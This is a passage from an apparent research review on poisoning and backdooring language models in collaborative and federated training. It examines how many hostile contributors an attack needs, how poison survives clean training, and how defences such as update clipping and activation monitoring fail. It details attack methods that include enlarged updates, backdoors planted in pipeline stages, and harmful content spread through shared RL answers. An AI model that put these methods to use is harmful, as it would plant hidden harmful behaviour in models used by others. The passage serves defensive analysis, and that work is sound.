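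This would explain the results when Sanderson's group poisoned both stages. After clean preference training of either kind, the first-stage backdoor's success rate was near zero, and it appeared to be gone. But the attack largely succeeded on larger models that had 2% of their refusals poisoned in the first stage and were then trained with a poisoned reward model, although neither attack had worked alone. The smallest model resisted the combined attack. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without removing it.

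With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference labels gave the attack a 100% success rate, compared with 92.8% from poisoning 1.5% of the labels alone. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of 4,500 refusals is about 23 examples, which may not be the same number as half a percent of the preference labels. The experiment therefore shows that a few poisoned examples in an earlier stage can help a later attack, but not that splitting a fixed number of examples is better.

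The combined attack also relied on a shared trigger. When Sanderson's group simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later attacker's trigger had most of the effect, and using both triggers at once did about as much as using that one alone. Strangers who attack different stages of a project therefore probably won't help each other much, but one person who contributes to both stages could use the same trigger in each.

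Later clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning to teach models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. Right after this fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time, so a test at that point would have found almost no sign of the backdoor. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 40–98% on the kind of tasks used in training and 13–30% on other tasks. The tool could always supply correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than trying to solve the problem.

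These results suggest that the effect of later training depends on whether it discourages the specific behaviour the backdoor triggers. Sanderson and Hu both used preference data about harmlessness from the same Anthropic collection. In Sanderson's experiments, the backdoor made the model give harmful answers, and this behaviour stopped appearing after clean DPO. In Hu's, the backdoor made an agent run a command, and its success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The agent presumably learned little about which commands to run from preferences about how to answer rude or dangerous questions. The two groups' models and training also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

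### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Souly's results suggest that clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found cases where a backdoor barely formed without it.

In their main experiment, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B had instructions to answer everything in German, and it wrote lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists and went on answering in English. But when the training set also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never without it. (Training a model on another's output can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.)

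More training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the training could link German to either. It favours the task because the task is a much larger feature of the example than one name, so a smaller change to the model is enough to learn that link. An ordinary conversation has no list to continue, so no German appears. The clean lists have the same task without German, so only the name can explain the German in the poisoned examples.

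In the formula, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The model should show this fraction of the unwanted trait when it meets the trigger in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c describe how strongly the training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. They work like imaginary examples that contradict each link, and a is much smaller than c. With the constants Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the formula gives:

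| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Formula | German answers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 59% |

The way L changes is more informative than its exact values, since L isn't strictly a percentage of answers. As n_c grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), a ceiling set by the number of poisoned examples. This is close to Souly's finding that once there is plenty of similar clean data, adding more hardly matters and the result depends on the number of poisoned examples. The experiment also had a minimum count, as Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones.

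The formula can't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. It also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, although switching to a simpler optimiser removed the effect in the German experiment.

This effect requires clean data that resembles the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, German disappeared from the model's answers. The effect was also smaller with harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen on examples of cheating on a task's grading, with a special instruction as the trigger. When that instruction was present, adding similar clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. But contributors to one project often work on the same task, so honest members could supply the contrasting data an attacker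 needs. A coordinator who tested one contributor's data separately might see little wrong with it.

### Harmful answers without a trigger

A small number of examples can also make a model openly unsafe, with no trigger needed. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, presented in 2025, found that even 100 unusual examples picked from a harmless dataset were enough to make several models much less safe.

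These results don't clearly add support for a fixed number, because the attacker chose the whole training set in both. Ten poisoned examples out of ten is also a share of 100%. The model had learned to refuse in earlier training, and nothing in the new data reinforced that.

In a shared project, honest contributors can supply refusals, and these should affect the two kinds of attack differently. Suppose the training data contains h harmful answers and r refusals to the same kind of request, and p is the model's probability of answering harmfully. Training tries to minimise

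−h ln p − r ln(1 − p),

and the minimum is at p = h/(h + r). Without a trigger, then, the share decides, and more refusals push p down. With a trigger, the model can treat the triggered requests as a separate kind. All the examples of that kind have harmful answers, so r is zero and p should approach 100% however many refusals there are elsewhere. The remaining question is whether there are enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the distinction, and that is more naturally a matter of number.

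In Sanderson's first stage, all 90 harmful answers followed requests with the trigger, and all 4,410 refusals followed requests without it. The formula therefore predicts harmful answers to 100% of requests with the trigger and 0% of requests without it, which is close to the measured rates of above 90% and near zero. If the same 90 examples had lacked a trigger, the refusals would have directly contradicted them, and the formula would predict harmful answers to only 2% of requests.

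This share counts only answers to harmful requests, as in the earlier estimate for a federation of ten. A project therefore can't rely on its size for protection against open loss of safety either, unless its new members contribute refusals.

A similar argument appears in the comments under the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, where clean data is said to counteract a behaviour that has no trigger, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean data. One commenter uses this to explain why a mixture of half strongly poisoned and half clean data had a weaker effect than a mixture of half strongly and half weakly poisoned data. The argument also fits work on subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues, which Clarke and colleagues cite. In that work, a trait barely passed from one model to another once a quarter of the data came from a model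 without the trait. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, where a name was the trigger, far larger amounts of clean data made the trait stronger.

Clean data that contains the trigger should be effective against a backdoor, and apparently it is. According to the press report *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Souly's group found that 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made a backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 nearly removed it. But a coordinator doesn't normally know the trigger.

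The argument has two weaknesses. Clean preference training suppressed Sanderson's backdoor even though none of that data contained the trigger, so the model must have applied some of what it learned about ordinary harmful requests to triggered ones. A short fine-tuning run also may not reach the minimum in the formula, in which case the number of poisoned examples could matter even without a trigger.

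Most experiments on harmful data without a trigger don't separate the number of harmful examples from their share of the data. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a summary of the work by Bowen's group, describes three situations: an attacker who controls the whole mixture of harmless and harmful data, one who can only contaminate somebody else's dataset, and a developer who collects biased data by accident. The group found that even a small fraction of poisoned data could produce harmful behaviour, and that OpenAI's moderation systems didn't prevent this in GPT models. The federated experiments by Ye's group are more consistent with share mattering than number, since 30 attackers among 100 did about as much harm as three among ten. A cleaner test would keep the number of harmful answers fixed and add only refusals in one set of runs and only ordinary instructions in another. If the argument is right,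 safety should recover in the first set and hardly change in the second.

Clean data without refusals may also change which prompts reveal the damage. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. An ordinary safety test without the trigger would have caught the first model but not the second.

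## From poisoned examples to poisoned contributors

A coordinator decides which people to admit, so it helps to convert both kinds of result into a number of people. Suppose a group has m contributors and each may add up to N examples. If an attack needs T poisoned examples, T/N hostile contributors (rounded up) are enough, whatever the group's size. If the attack needs a share s of the contributors, it takes s × m hostile contributors, a number that grows with the group.

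The table uses N = 500, the amount each contributor held in several of the experiments with ten contributors. It also uses T = 250 and s = 20%, the smallest hostile share that Tao and colleagues tested.

| Group size m | Hostile contributors needed if 250 examples suffice | Hostile contributors needed if the attack takes a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 |

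The figure of 250 is only an illustration, since it comes from the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining. Shares smaller than 20% also did damage, so 20% isn't a threshold either.

The middle column probably suits backdoors better, and the right-hand column suits open loss of safety, where honest refusals compete with the harmful answers. If the middle column is right, the way to make an attack harder is to lower N. An attacker needs five contributors if each can submit up to 50 examples, and 25 if each can submit up to ten.

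### What averaging does to a lone attacker

The calculation for the middle column assumes that someone shuffles all the data together, as Souly's group did. Their fine-tuning runs went through the data once, in batches of 32. Each poisoned example therefore made up 1/32 of one update, and adding clean data increased the number of updates without changing that share.

In federated averaging, by contrast, adding contributors reduces each one's weight in an update without increasing the number of updates, provided everyone takes part in every round. If all m contributors hold the same amount of data, each has a weight of 1/m. Over 100 rounds, a lone attacker therefore adds the equivalent of ten full updates in a group of ten, but only a tenth of an update in a group of 1,000.

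Drawing a few contributors per round doesn't change this total on average, but it makes the result depend more on chance. With three per round, the attacker takes part in 3/m of the rounds and has a third of the weight each time, which again averages 1/m per round.

| Group size | Total weight of a lone attacker over 100 rounds, in full updates | Rounds it joins on average, with three drawn per round | Chance that it never takes part |
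|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | practically zero |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 74% |

(These are averages over many runs. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) models the number of attackers per round with the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing without replacement, and compares this with a single attacker who appears at regular intervals.)

An attacker can also increase its weight by overstating how many examples it has. If one contributor among 100 claims 5,000 examples and the others truthfully report 500 each, its weight rises from 1% to about 9%.

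Repeated participation may offset the dilution in two ways. First, a coordinator with more contributors may train for longer to use everyone's data. If each contributor takes part in 30 rounds, three at a time, a group of ten needs 100 rounds and a group of 1,000 needs 10,000. The lone attacker then adds the equivalent of ten full updates in either group, so the size of the group makes no difference to the attacker's total contribution, as with pooled data.

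Second, the attacker pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the effects can add up. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* treats the backdoor as a signal that builds up over training rounds. In its experiments, the signal peaked later when fewer contributors held poisoned data, so having fewer of them may delay a backdoor without preventing it.

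A toy calculation shows what this depends on. Let b be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). Everyone takes part in every round, and the attacker's own copy learns the backdoor completely each time, so averaging closes 1/m of the remaining gap. Honest training meanwhile wears away a fraction f of whatever is there. The strength settles where gain and loss are equal:

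(1 − b)/m = f·b, which gives b = 1/(1 + f·m).

If honest training doesn't weaken the backdoor (f = 0), it eventually reaches full strength in a group of any size, though a larger group takes more rounds. If f is 1%, the backdoor's strength settles at 91% for ten contributors, 50% for 100 and 9% for 1,000. So even slow forgetting would protect a large group.

The evidence on f is mixed. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, honest training barely reduced the harmful answers after the attackers left, which suggests f was close to zero there. But honest contributors whose data includes refusals should reduce harmful answers faster. Backdoors in older, smaller networks also faded quickly when the attacker only trained on poisoned data.

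### Enlarged updates

That last finding comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which also showed how an attacker can avoid the dilution. The attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its difference from the shared model by the factor that averaging will divide it by, so the whole change survives. If training has nearly converged, the honest updates largely cancel one another, and the new shared model is close to the attacker's.

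They tried this with a small image classifier trained by 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. A single attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Poisoned data alone failed to introduce the backdoor in one round. Over many rounds, attackers who only poisoned their data had to make up 20% of the participants to do as well as attackers who also enlarged their updates and made up 1%.

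The difference was larger for a word-prediction model with about 80,000 participants. Eight attackers who enlarged their updates reached 50% success. For attackers who only poisoned their data, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number needed as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another. Either way, enlarging the updates can reduce the number of attackers needed by a factor of 50 or more.

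Limiting the size of updates closes this route, at least in its simple form. If the coordinator shrinks every oversized update to an ordinary size, a lone attacker among 1,000 equal contributors again has a thousandth of the weight. But the coordinator has to be able to measure each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, prevents the coordinator from inspecting individual ones.

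A size limit may not be enough by itself either. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 existing defences with attacks designed against them, using one to four hostile contributors out of 20. They argue that a defence against large deviations still allows small ones, while a defence that cleans the model afterwards works only on small ones. An attacker who knows the defence can choose a deviation of the size it misses. They assume the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which is far more than most real attackers would know.

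Enlarging updates may also be harder with language models. *FedGraph* reports that when hostile contributors doubled their updates, the shared model collapsed into repetitive nonsense, which any coordinator would notice. It doesn't give the number of attackers in that run. With one attacker in ten, doubling its update should have roughly the same effect as adding a second attacker, and two attackers didn't break the model. So the collapse probably involved several attackers, and it is weak evidence about a lone attacker that enlarges its update more carefully.

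### A guaranteed minimum

Could a cleverer way of combining contributions make the group immune? Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved that none can, under fairly general conditions. In their setting, m parties submit training data in turn, and a fixed procedure produces a model from it. Pick any bad outcome, such as the finished model failing on a particular test question, and let μ be the chance that it happens without an attack. An attacker who controls k of the parties can raise this chance to about

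μ^(1 − pk/m).

Here p, between 0 and 1, measures how far the hostile parties' data may stray from what they would honestly have sent. At p = 0.2, about four fifths of their data is still honest. At p = 1, the attacker chooses all of their data but may still send only correctly labeled examples that an honest party could have sent.

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), an earlier version by the same three authors, describes the attack as trial and error. On a hostile party's turn, the attacker draws an ordinary example and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker submits that example; otherwise, it draws again. For a large language model, this would require simulating whole training runs to choose one example, so the attack is useful as a proof but impractical.

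If the chance of a bad outcome is 5% and p = 1, an attacker who controls 10% of the parties can raise that chance to 0.05^0.9, or 6.7%. An attacker who controls 20% can raise it to 0.05^0.8, or 9.1%, and one who controls half can raise it to 22%.

These increases are tiny next to the damage in the federated experiments. In one of Tao's comparisons, two hostile contributors in ten raised Llama's share of unsafe answers from 24% to 79%. If we treat 24% as the chance of an unsafe answer to one particular request, the theorem guarantees only 0.24^0.8, or about 32%. (This is a loose comparison, because the theorem is about the chance of an outcome over repeated training runs, while the experiments count answers from one finished model.)

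The minimum is low partly because it has to hold for every possible procedure, including ones that are very hard to attack. In one such procedure, the bad outcome happens only if all m parties independently send an unlucky example, each with chance r, so μ = r^m. An attacker who controls k parties can make sure that theirs are unlucky, which raises the chance of the bad outcome to r^(m − k) = μ^(1 − k/m). This equals the guaranteed figure for p = 1, so no larger guarantee could cover every procedure. The example therefore rules out the larger guarantee stated in the 2018 version, which would give 14.5% instead of 6.7% in the first case above. Federated averaging is much easier to attack, since a hostile contributor can shift the model even if no one else sends an unlucky example.

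The attackers in the experiments also have more freedom. Tao's hostile contributors send only harmful answers, which honest contributors would rarely or never send.

As the group grows, the guarantee for a single attacker shrinks to almost nothing. With one attacker in 1,000, the 5% rises to about 5.02%. But this is a lower limit on what the best attack can do, so one attacker in 1,000 may still be harmful.

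### One attacker in a growing group

Keeping the number of hostile contributors fixed while adding honest ones would directly test which column of the first table is correct. There seems to be no published poisoning experiment of this kind with a language model. When Ye's group increased the number of contributors to 50 and 100, it raised the number of attackers in proportion.

The more common experiment adds attackers to a group of fixed size. Each additional attacker raises both the number of poisoned examples and the attackers' share of the group, so either could explain a higher success rate. *FedGraph* had ten contributors throughout and tried five kinds of backdoor. Without a defence, the average success rate was 10% with one attacker, 16% with two and 38% with three, a more gradual climb than in the figures for BadNets alone. In the main experiments on Llama, four attackers who taught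 the model to insult its users reached 68%.

Experiments with other kinds of network have come closer, and their results conflict. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) studied networks that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. As the group grew, an attack that apparently relied on a single hostile contributor became much less successful, working less than 10% of the time with 100 contributors. An attack by a fixed share of the group remained about as successful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that ordinary data poisoning became much weaker when more participants took part in each round.

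In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a lone attacker using model poisoning still succeeded in a group of 100. The backdoor was missing in some rounds where only honest contributors took part, but the finished model had it. We would expect this contrast with the graph networks if averaging dilutes ordinary updates but manipulated updates can avoid this dilution.

*Let's Focus* (2024) fits less neatly. It compared one attacker among five contributors with one among ten, and halving the group didn't double the attack's success. Its explanation is that the part of the network that extracts features from the input was frozen, and the attack exploited this. LoRA training also keeps most of a model fixed, but the adapter can still change how the model processes text, so the parallel is loose. Both groups were also far smaller than 1,000 contributors.

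Research on "distributed" backdoors, where each attacker trains on only a piece of the trigger, has a similar gap. *SoK* (2026), a review of this work, found that none of the studies it examined varied the number of attackers independently of how the trigger was divided. If dividing the trigger appears to help an attack, the reason could therefore just be that there were more attackers.

The missing experiment looks feasible. *FedAttr* (2026), a study of how to identify whose data went into a shared model, fine-tuned language models with one to three billion weights. It kept the number of contributors with specially marked text at three while enlarging the group from ten to 20, 50 and 100. Replacing the marked text with poison would give almost the right test. The test should include one set of runs with a fixed number of rounds and another in which the rounds increase with the group. If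 the averaging argument is right, a lone attacker should become less effective as the group grows in the first set, and in the second its success should depend mainly on how quickly honest training removes the poison's effect.

### Poison spread among honest contributors

All of these calculations assume that the poison comes from a few hostile contributors, but it can also come in small amounts from many unwitting ones. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen: companies that train on their users' conversations may collect poisoned ones from people outside the joint training.

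Spreading poisoned data across more contributors seems to make it more effective. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ten honest contributors over 100 rounds, and varied how many contributors had poisoned data and how much each one had.

| Contributors with poison | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
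| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |

In the last two rows, the backdoor worked at least as well when every contributor had a little poison as when only some did, even though the total amount was half as large. This is probably because a contributor's local copy learns the backdoor from its first poisoned examples and gains little from the rest, while the copies without poison weaken the backdoor when all the copies are averaged. Souly's group suspected a similar waste of poisoned examples in pooled training.

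*ProtegoFed* also found that the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each contributor's data was poisoned and was pronounced at about 10%. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors. Zhao and colleagues also tested a method for finding poisoned examples in pooled data by having each of ten contributors apply it only to its own data. It caught 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still succeeded 22% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of trigger. Each contributor had too few examples for the method to separate the poisoned ones reliably.

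When poison is spread across everyone's data, recruiting more contributors does not dilute it. Suppose no contributor is hostile, but 2% of each one's 500 examples are poisoned. Ten contributors then bring 100 poisoned examples, 100 bring 1,000, and 1,000 bring 10,000. The poisoned share stays at 2% while the number rises, so a larger group is no safer by either measure.

The same holds for open loss of safety. *FedDetox* (2026) considers honest contributors who don't know that their data contains unsafe examples, from unfiltered web pages, personal chat logs or saved attack prompts. Suppose each contributor's 500 examples include 15 refusals and five harmful answers. Only 1% of the data is then unsafe, but a quarter of the responses to harmful requests are harmful. These shares are the same whether the group has ten members or 1,000.

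## When participants hold part of the model or share generated answers

In the cases so far, the coordinator averages all contributors' updates, so honest updates dilute hostile ones. Some projects that mostly need computing power divide the work differently. A contributor might hold a few layers of the model that nobody else holds, or write practice answers for the others to learn from. In these projects, having one hostile contributor in ten has a quite different effect than it does when updates are averaged.

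### Holding a few layers

Large models often don't fit on one volunteer's computer. Pipeline training splits the model into stages, each made of consecutive layers, and gives each stage to a different contributor. The first stage turns text into lists of numbers called activations and passes them to the second stage, and so on until the last stage predicts the next word. Error signals called gradients then travel back through the stages, and each contributor uses them to adjust its own layers. In the simplest version, only one contributor holds each stage, so there is no second copy to average with theirs, and the finished model contains whatever weights they hand over.

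In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested what one such contributor could do. They split a Llama 3.2 chat model with 1 billion weights into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held the second stage, so it saw only activations, not the text of the conversations.

The attacker therefore prepared the backdoor in advance on its own copy of the public base model. It trained only the layers it would later hold, until the copy gave harmful answers whenever a trigger was present. During the joint training, it gradually added the resulting changes to its stage.

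With the trigger present, the safety rate fell from 80% to 6%, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The attacker didn't cause the initial 20% of unsafe answers, since a run without any attacker also ended with about 20%. The model learned the finance task almost as well as in the clean run, so a coordinator who watched only the training curves would have seen nothing wrong.

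The backdoor also survived realignment, which is further safety training after the joint run, and still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start of the joint training, realignment erased it. But the realignment was gentle, running for as many steps as the attacker's own preparation at only a tenth of the learning rate. Stronger realignment might have removed more of the backdoor, though it might also have made the model less useful.

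Ersoy and colleagues name two limits on the attack. The attacker needs the base model, though they think any decentralised project would have to share it anyway. The attacker must also know exactly which layers it will hold. It could avoid this second limit by preparing a change for every possible stage, but that would take more work. Ersoy and colleagues leave LoRA training and countermeasures to future work, and their results come from one small model and one fine-tuning dataset.

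This attacker was one of four contributors and had sole control of a quarter of the layers. A project with more stages would give each contributor fewer layers, which might make the attack harder, but the experiment didn't vary the number of stages.

In split learning, a related arrangement, a data owner keeps some of the model's layers and a server holds the rest. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that either side can plant a backdoor, but that this is harder for the server because it can't see the raw text or insert a trigger into it. The attacker in the middle of the pipeline had the same problem and solved it by preparing the backdoor beforehand.

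### Checking what passes between stages

Bigger pipeline projects keep several copies of each stage, which process different batches of text and then average their updates. This restores some dilution of an attacker's influence, but only among the copies of one stage. In a network of 128 workers arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each, a lone attacker contributes one-eighth of the averaged update for its stage.

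*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) used this layout to test a way of catching hostile workers. Trusted computers sit between the stages and keep a running average of the activations and gradients that each stage sends. If a worker sends values too far from the average, a trusted computer flags it, and repeated violations lead to a ban. Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 training steps, because the average has to start out uncorrupted.

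All the attacks in the experiments were meant to disrupt training. Hostile workers sent constants, random noise, numbers with flipped signs, or out-of-date values. In one test that mixed these attacks, three of the eight workers at each stage were hostile. The system caught 92% of the hostile workers, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. With a larger model of 4 billion weights, it caught 69%.

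It missed some attacks completely, such as random sign flips in the gradients, but these increased the model's prediction error only slightly. More generally, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a worker that stays below the detection threshold can shift the result of training by at most an amount proportional to the threshold.

This is reassuring about disruption but not about backdoors, which Dolatabadi and colleagues list among the remaining threats. The attack by Ersoy's group hardly changed the prediction error on ordinary text, so a system could pass every test in *SENTINEL* and still let a backdoor through. Nobody seems to have tested *SENTINEL* against that attack. *SENTINEL* did catch attackers who knew the method and drifted slowly away from the average, because honest workers supplied most of that average. But if a stage has only one holder, the average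 consists entirely of that holder's own past values.

The method also needs an honest majority among the copies of every stage, which is harder to arrange than an honest majority overall. The main experiments spread the attackers evenly. If 32 of the 128 workers were hostile and the project instead assigned everyone to stages at random, a simple calculation gives about an 84% chance that at least one stage would have four or more hostile workers out of eight. With 13 hostile workers, the chance is about 6%. More copies per stage would help, because the hostile share of a larger group tends to be closer to the overall share.

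### Learning from other contributors' answers

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, a model generates several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Generating the answers takes much of the computation, and contributors can do this separately and exchange the answers as plain text.

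*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of this kind. Each contributor has its own model, shares questions with reference answers and its model's attempts, and chooses which of the others' attempts to learn from. In a network of eight small models, total reward was 94% higher when the models learned half from their own answers and half from each other's than when they shared nothing. The answer format the scoring program expected spread through the network almost immediately, and the team dropped a separate reward for it.

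Unwanted behavior can spread in the same way. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) point out in *Hail to the Thief* that a correct answer gets one score for everything in it. If a hostile contributor adds unwanted content to a correct solution, the honest models therefore learn that content too.

The main experiments had four contributors training models with 1.5 billion weights on maths word problems and coding tasks. The hostile one tried to make the honest models insert a fixed phrase, calculate that two and two make five, import a code library that an attacker might control, or write needlessly long answers. Within 20 training iterations, the unwanted behaviour could appear in more than 60% of the honest models' answers. The phrase reached almost 100% within 40 iterations, the false sum levelled off at around 90%, and the library ended at just over 50%. In the last attack, answers more than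 doubled in length.

None of these targets was the refusal of harmful requests. The code library would be a real security problem, but the experiments show how quickly a habit can spread between models, not whether the models' safety training would withstand it.

Blagoev and colleagues argue that only the share of hostile contributors matters, so two in eight should do the same as one in four. A small calculation based on their analysis shows how the share enters. Suppose a fraction f of the answers to one question is poisoned and correct, and all the honest answers are wrong. The usual scoring rule subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each poisoned answer a score of √((1 − f)/f). The combined push from the poisoned answers is f times this, or

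√(f(1 − f)).

The push is 0.50 when half the answers are poisoned, 0.43 when a quarter are, and 0.10 when 1% are. It falls only by a factor of five from 50% to 1% because training heavily rewards correct answers when they are rare. Plain averaging would cut an attacker's weight by a factor of 50 over the same range.

This advantage disappears once the honest models get better. If half of their answers are correct, the push at 1% drops to about 0.01, and the correct honest answers get the same score as the poisoned ones. In the experiments, attacks failed when a very small share of the answers to each question was poisoned.

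Who picks the questions also matters. If everyone answers the same questions, poisoned answers compete with honest ones. If contributors choose their own, a hostile contributor writes every answer in its groups, leaving no honest answer for comparison. The false-sum attack used the second arrangement, and its success hardly fell when the hostile share was lower.

### What can check a shared answer

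Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, each honest contributor runs an incoming answer through its own model and rejects it if any word isn't among the 50 most likely at that point. This requires everyone to have the same model. The check stopped the phrase and the code library, but not the false sum, since "5" is plausible enough to pass.

The second defence uses a separate model with 14 billion weights to check each answer for errors or irrelevant material. It also stopped the phrase and the library, but the false sum spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. In a separate test, the checking model rejected 25% of good honest solutions.

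Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and written by the trained model itself, so they contained nothing false or improbable to detect. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answer length for each task. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by writing answers meant to fool the judge.

Some projects check how contributors produce the answers. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) let outsiders generate answers with a model of 32 billion weights, but updated the weights only on trusted computers. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal values, which a validator recomputed to check that the contributor had used the right weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a newer check of the same kind.

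*INTELLECT-2* also assigned questions by a fixed formula, so contributors couldn't choose their own, and checked answers for words the model was unlikely to have generated. These measures should make several of the attacks harder. But a contributor could still generate many genuine answers and submit only the ones it likes, unless the project also fixes the random choices made in generating them.

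The closest evidence on safety comes from ordinary training at a single site. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned questions to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding problems. After training on the maths set, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 76% of harmful requests containing the trigger, up from 9% before training. Without the trigger, it was about as safe as a model trained on clean questions. The attackers poisoned only the questions, and the model wrote the harmful answers. In a network where contributors bring their own questions, a hostile contributor could presumably submit poisoned ones, but the experiment didn't involve sharing.

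### Networks without a coordinator

Contributors can also exchange LoRA adapters directly with a few neighbours, each averaging the adapters it receives with its own. An attacker's share of each average then depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the network. If every contributor has three neighbours, an attacker's adapter makes up a quarter of each neighbour's average, and those neighbours pass part of its influence on to others.

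In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) put one attacker in a network of 16. Its backdoor made models refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger. The backdoor had almost no effect for the first twelve rounds. By the last round, the worst-affected honest contributor's model refused up to 78% of such requests, compared with 5% without an attacker.

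As a defence, the neighbours tested each incoming adapter separately, pooled their findings and voted on whether to reject it. This reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The defence works only if most contributors in every neighbourhood are honest. The test also checks specifically for unwanted refusals, so detecting a backdoor that produces harmful answers would require a different test.

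### One hostile contributor in sixteen

The table compares these roles in a hypothetical group of 16 equal contributors, one of them hostile.

| Role | What it controls | Hostile share | What dilutes it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor in federated averaging | Its data and its update | 1/16 of the weight in every layer | All the honest updates | The coordinator, by comparing updates |
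| Neighbour in a network without a coordinator (three neighbours each) | The adapter it sends out | 1/4 of the weight in each neighbour's average | The neighbours' other adapters | The neighbours, by testing and voting |
| Pipeline worker, four stages with four copies each | A quarter of the layers | 1/4 of the weight in those layers | The other three copies of its stage | Trusted computers between stages, so far only for disruption |
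| Pipeline worker, 16 stages with one copy each | 1/16 of the layers | All of the weight in those layers | No other copy | Mainly tests of the finished model |
| Answer writer, same questions for everyone | Some answers to every question | 1/16 of the answers to each question | Correct honest answers | Likelihood checks and judge models |
| Answer writer, own questions | All answers to its questions | 1/16 of the questions | Training on other questions | The same checks, plus assigned questions |

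The hostile contributor's share, averaged over all the layers or all the answers, is 1/16 in both pipeline rows and both answer-writing rows, as in federated averaging. The roles differ in how concentrated that share is. The pipeline experiment by Ersoy's group suggests that full control of a few layers can be enough for a backdoor, but no published experiment seems to compare the same attack across these roles.

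## How many hostile contributors robust averaging can tolerate

The coordinator can combine updates with a robust aggregation rule instead of a plain average. Researchers have designed many of these rules, which limit how far a hostile minority can move the result. Several come with a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the hostile share of contributors stays below a threshold called the breakdown point.

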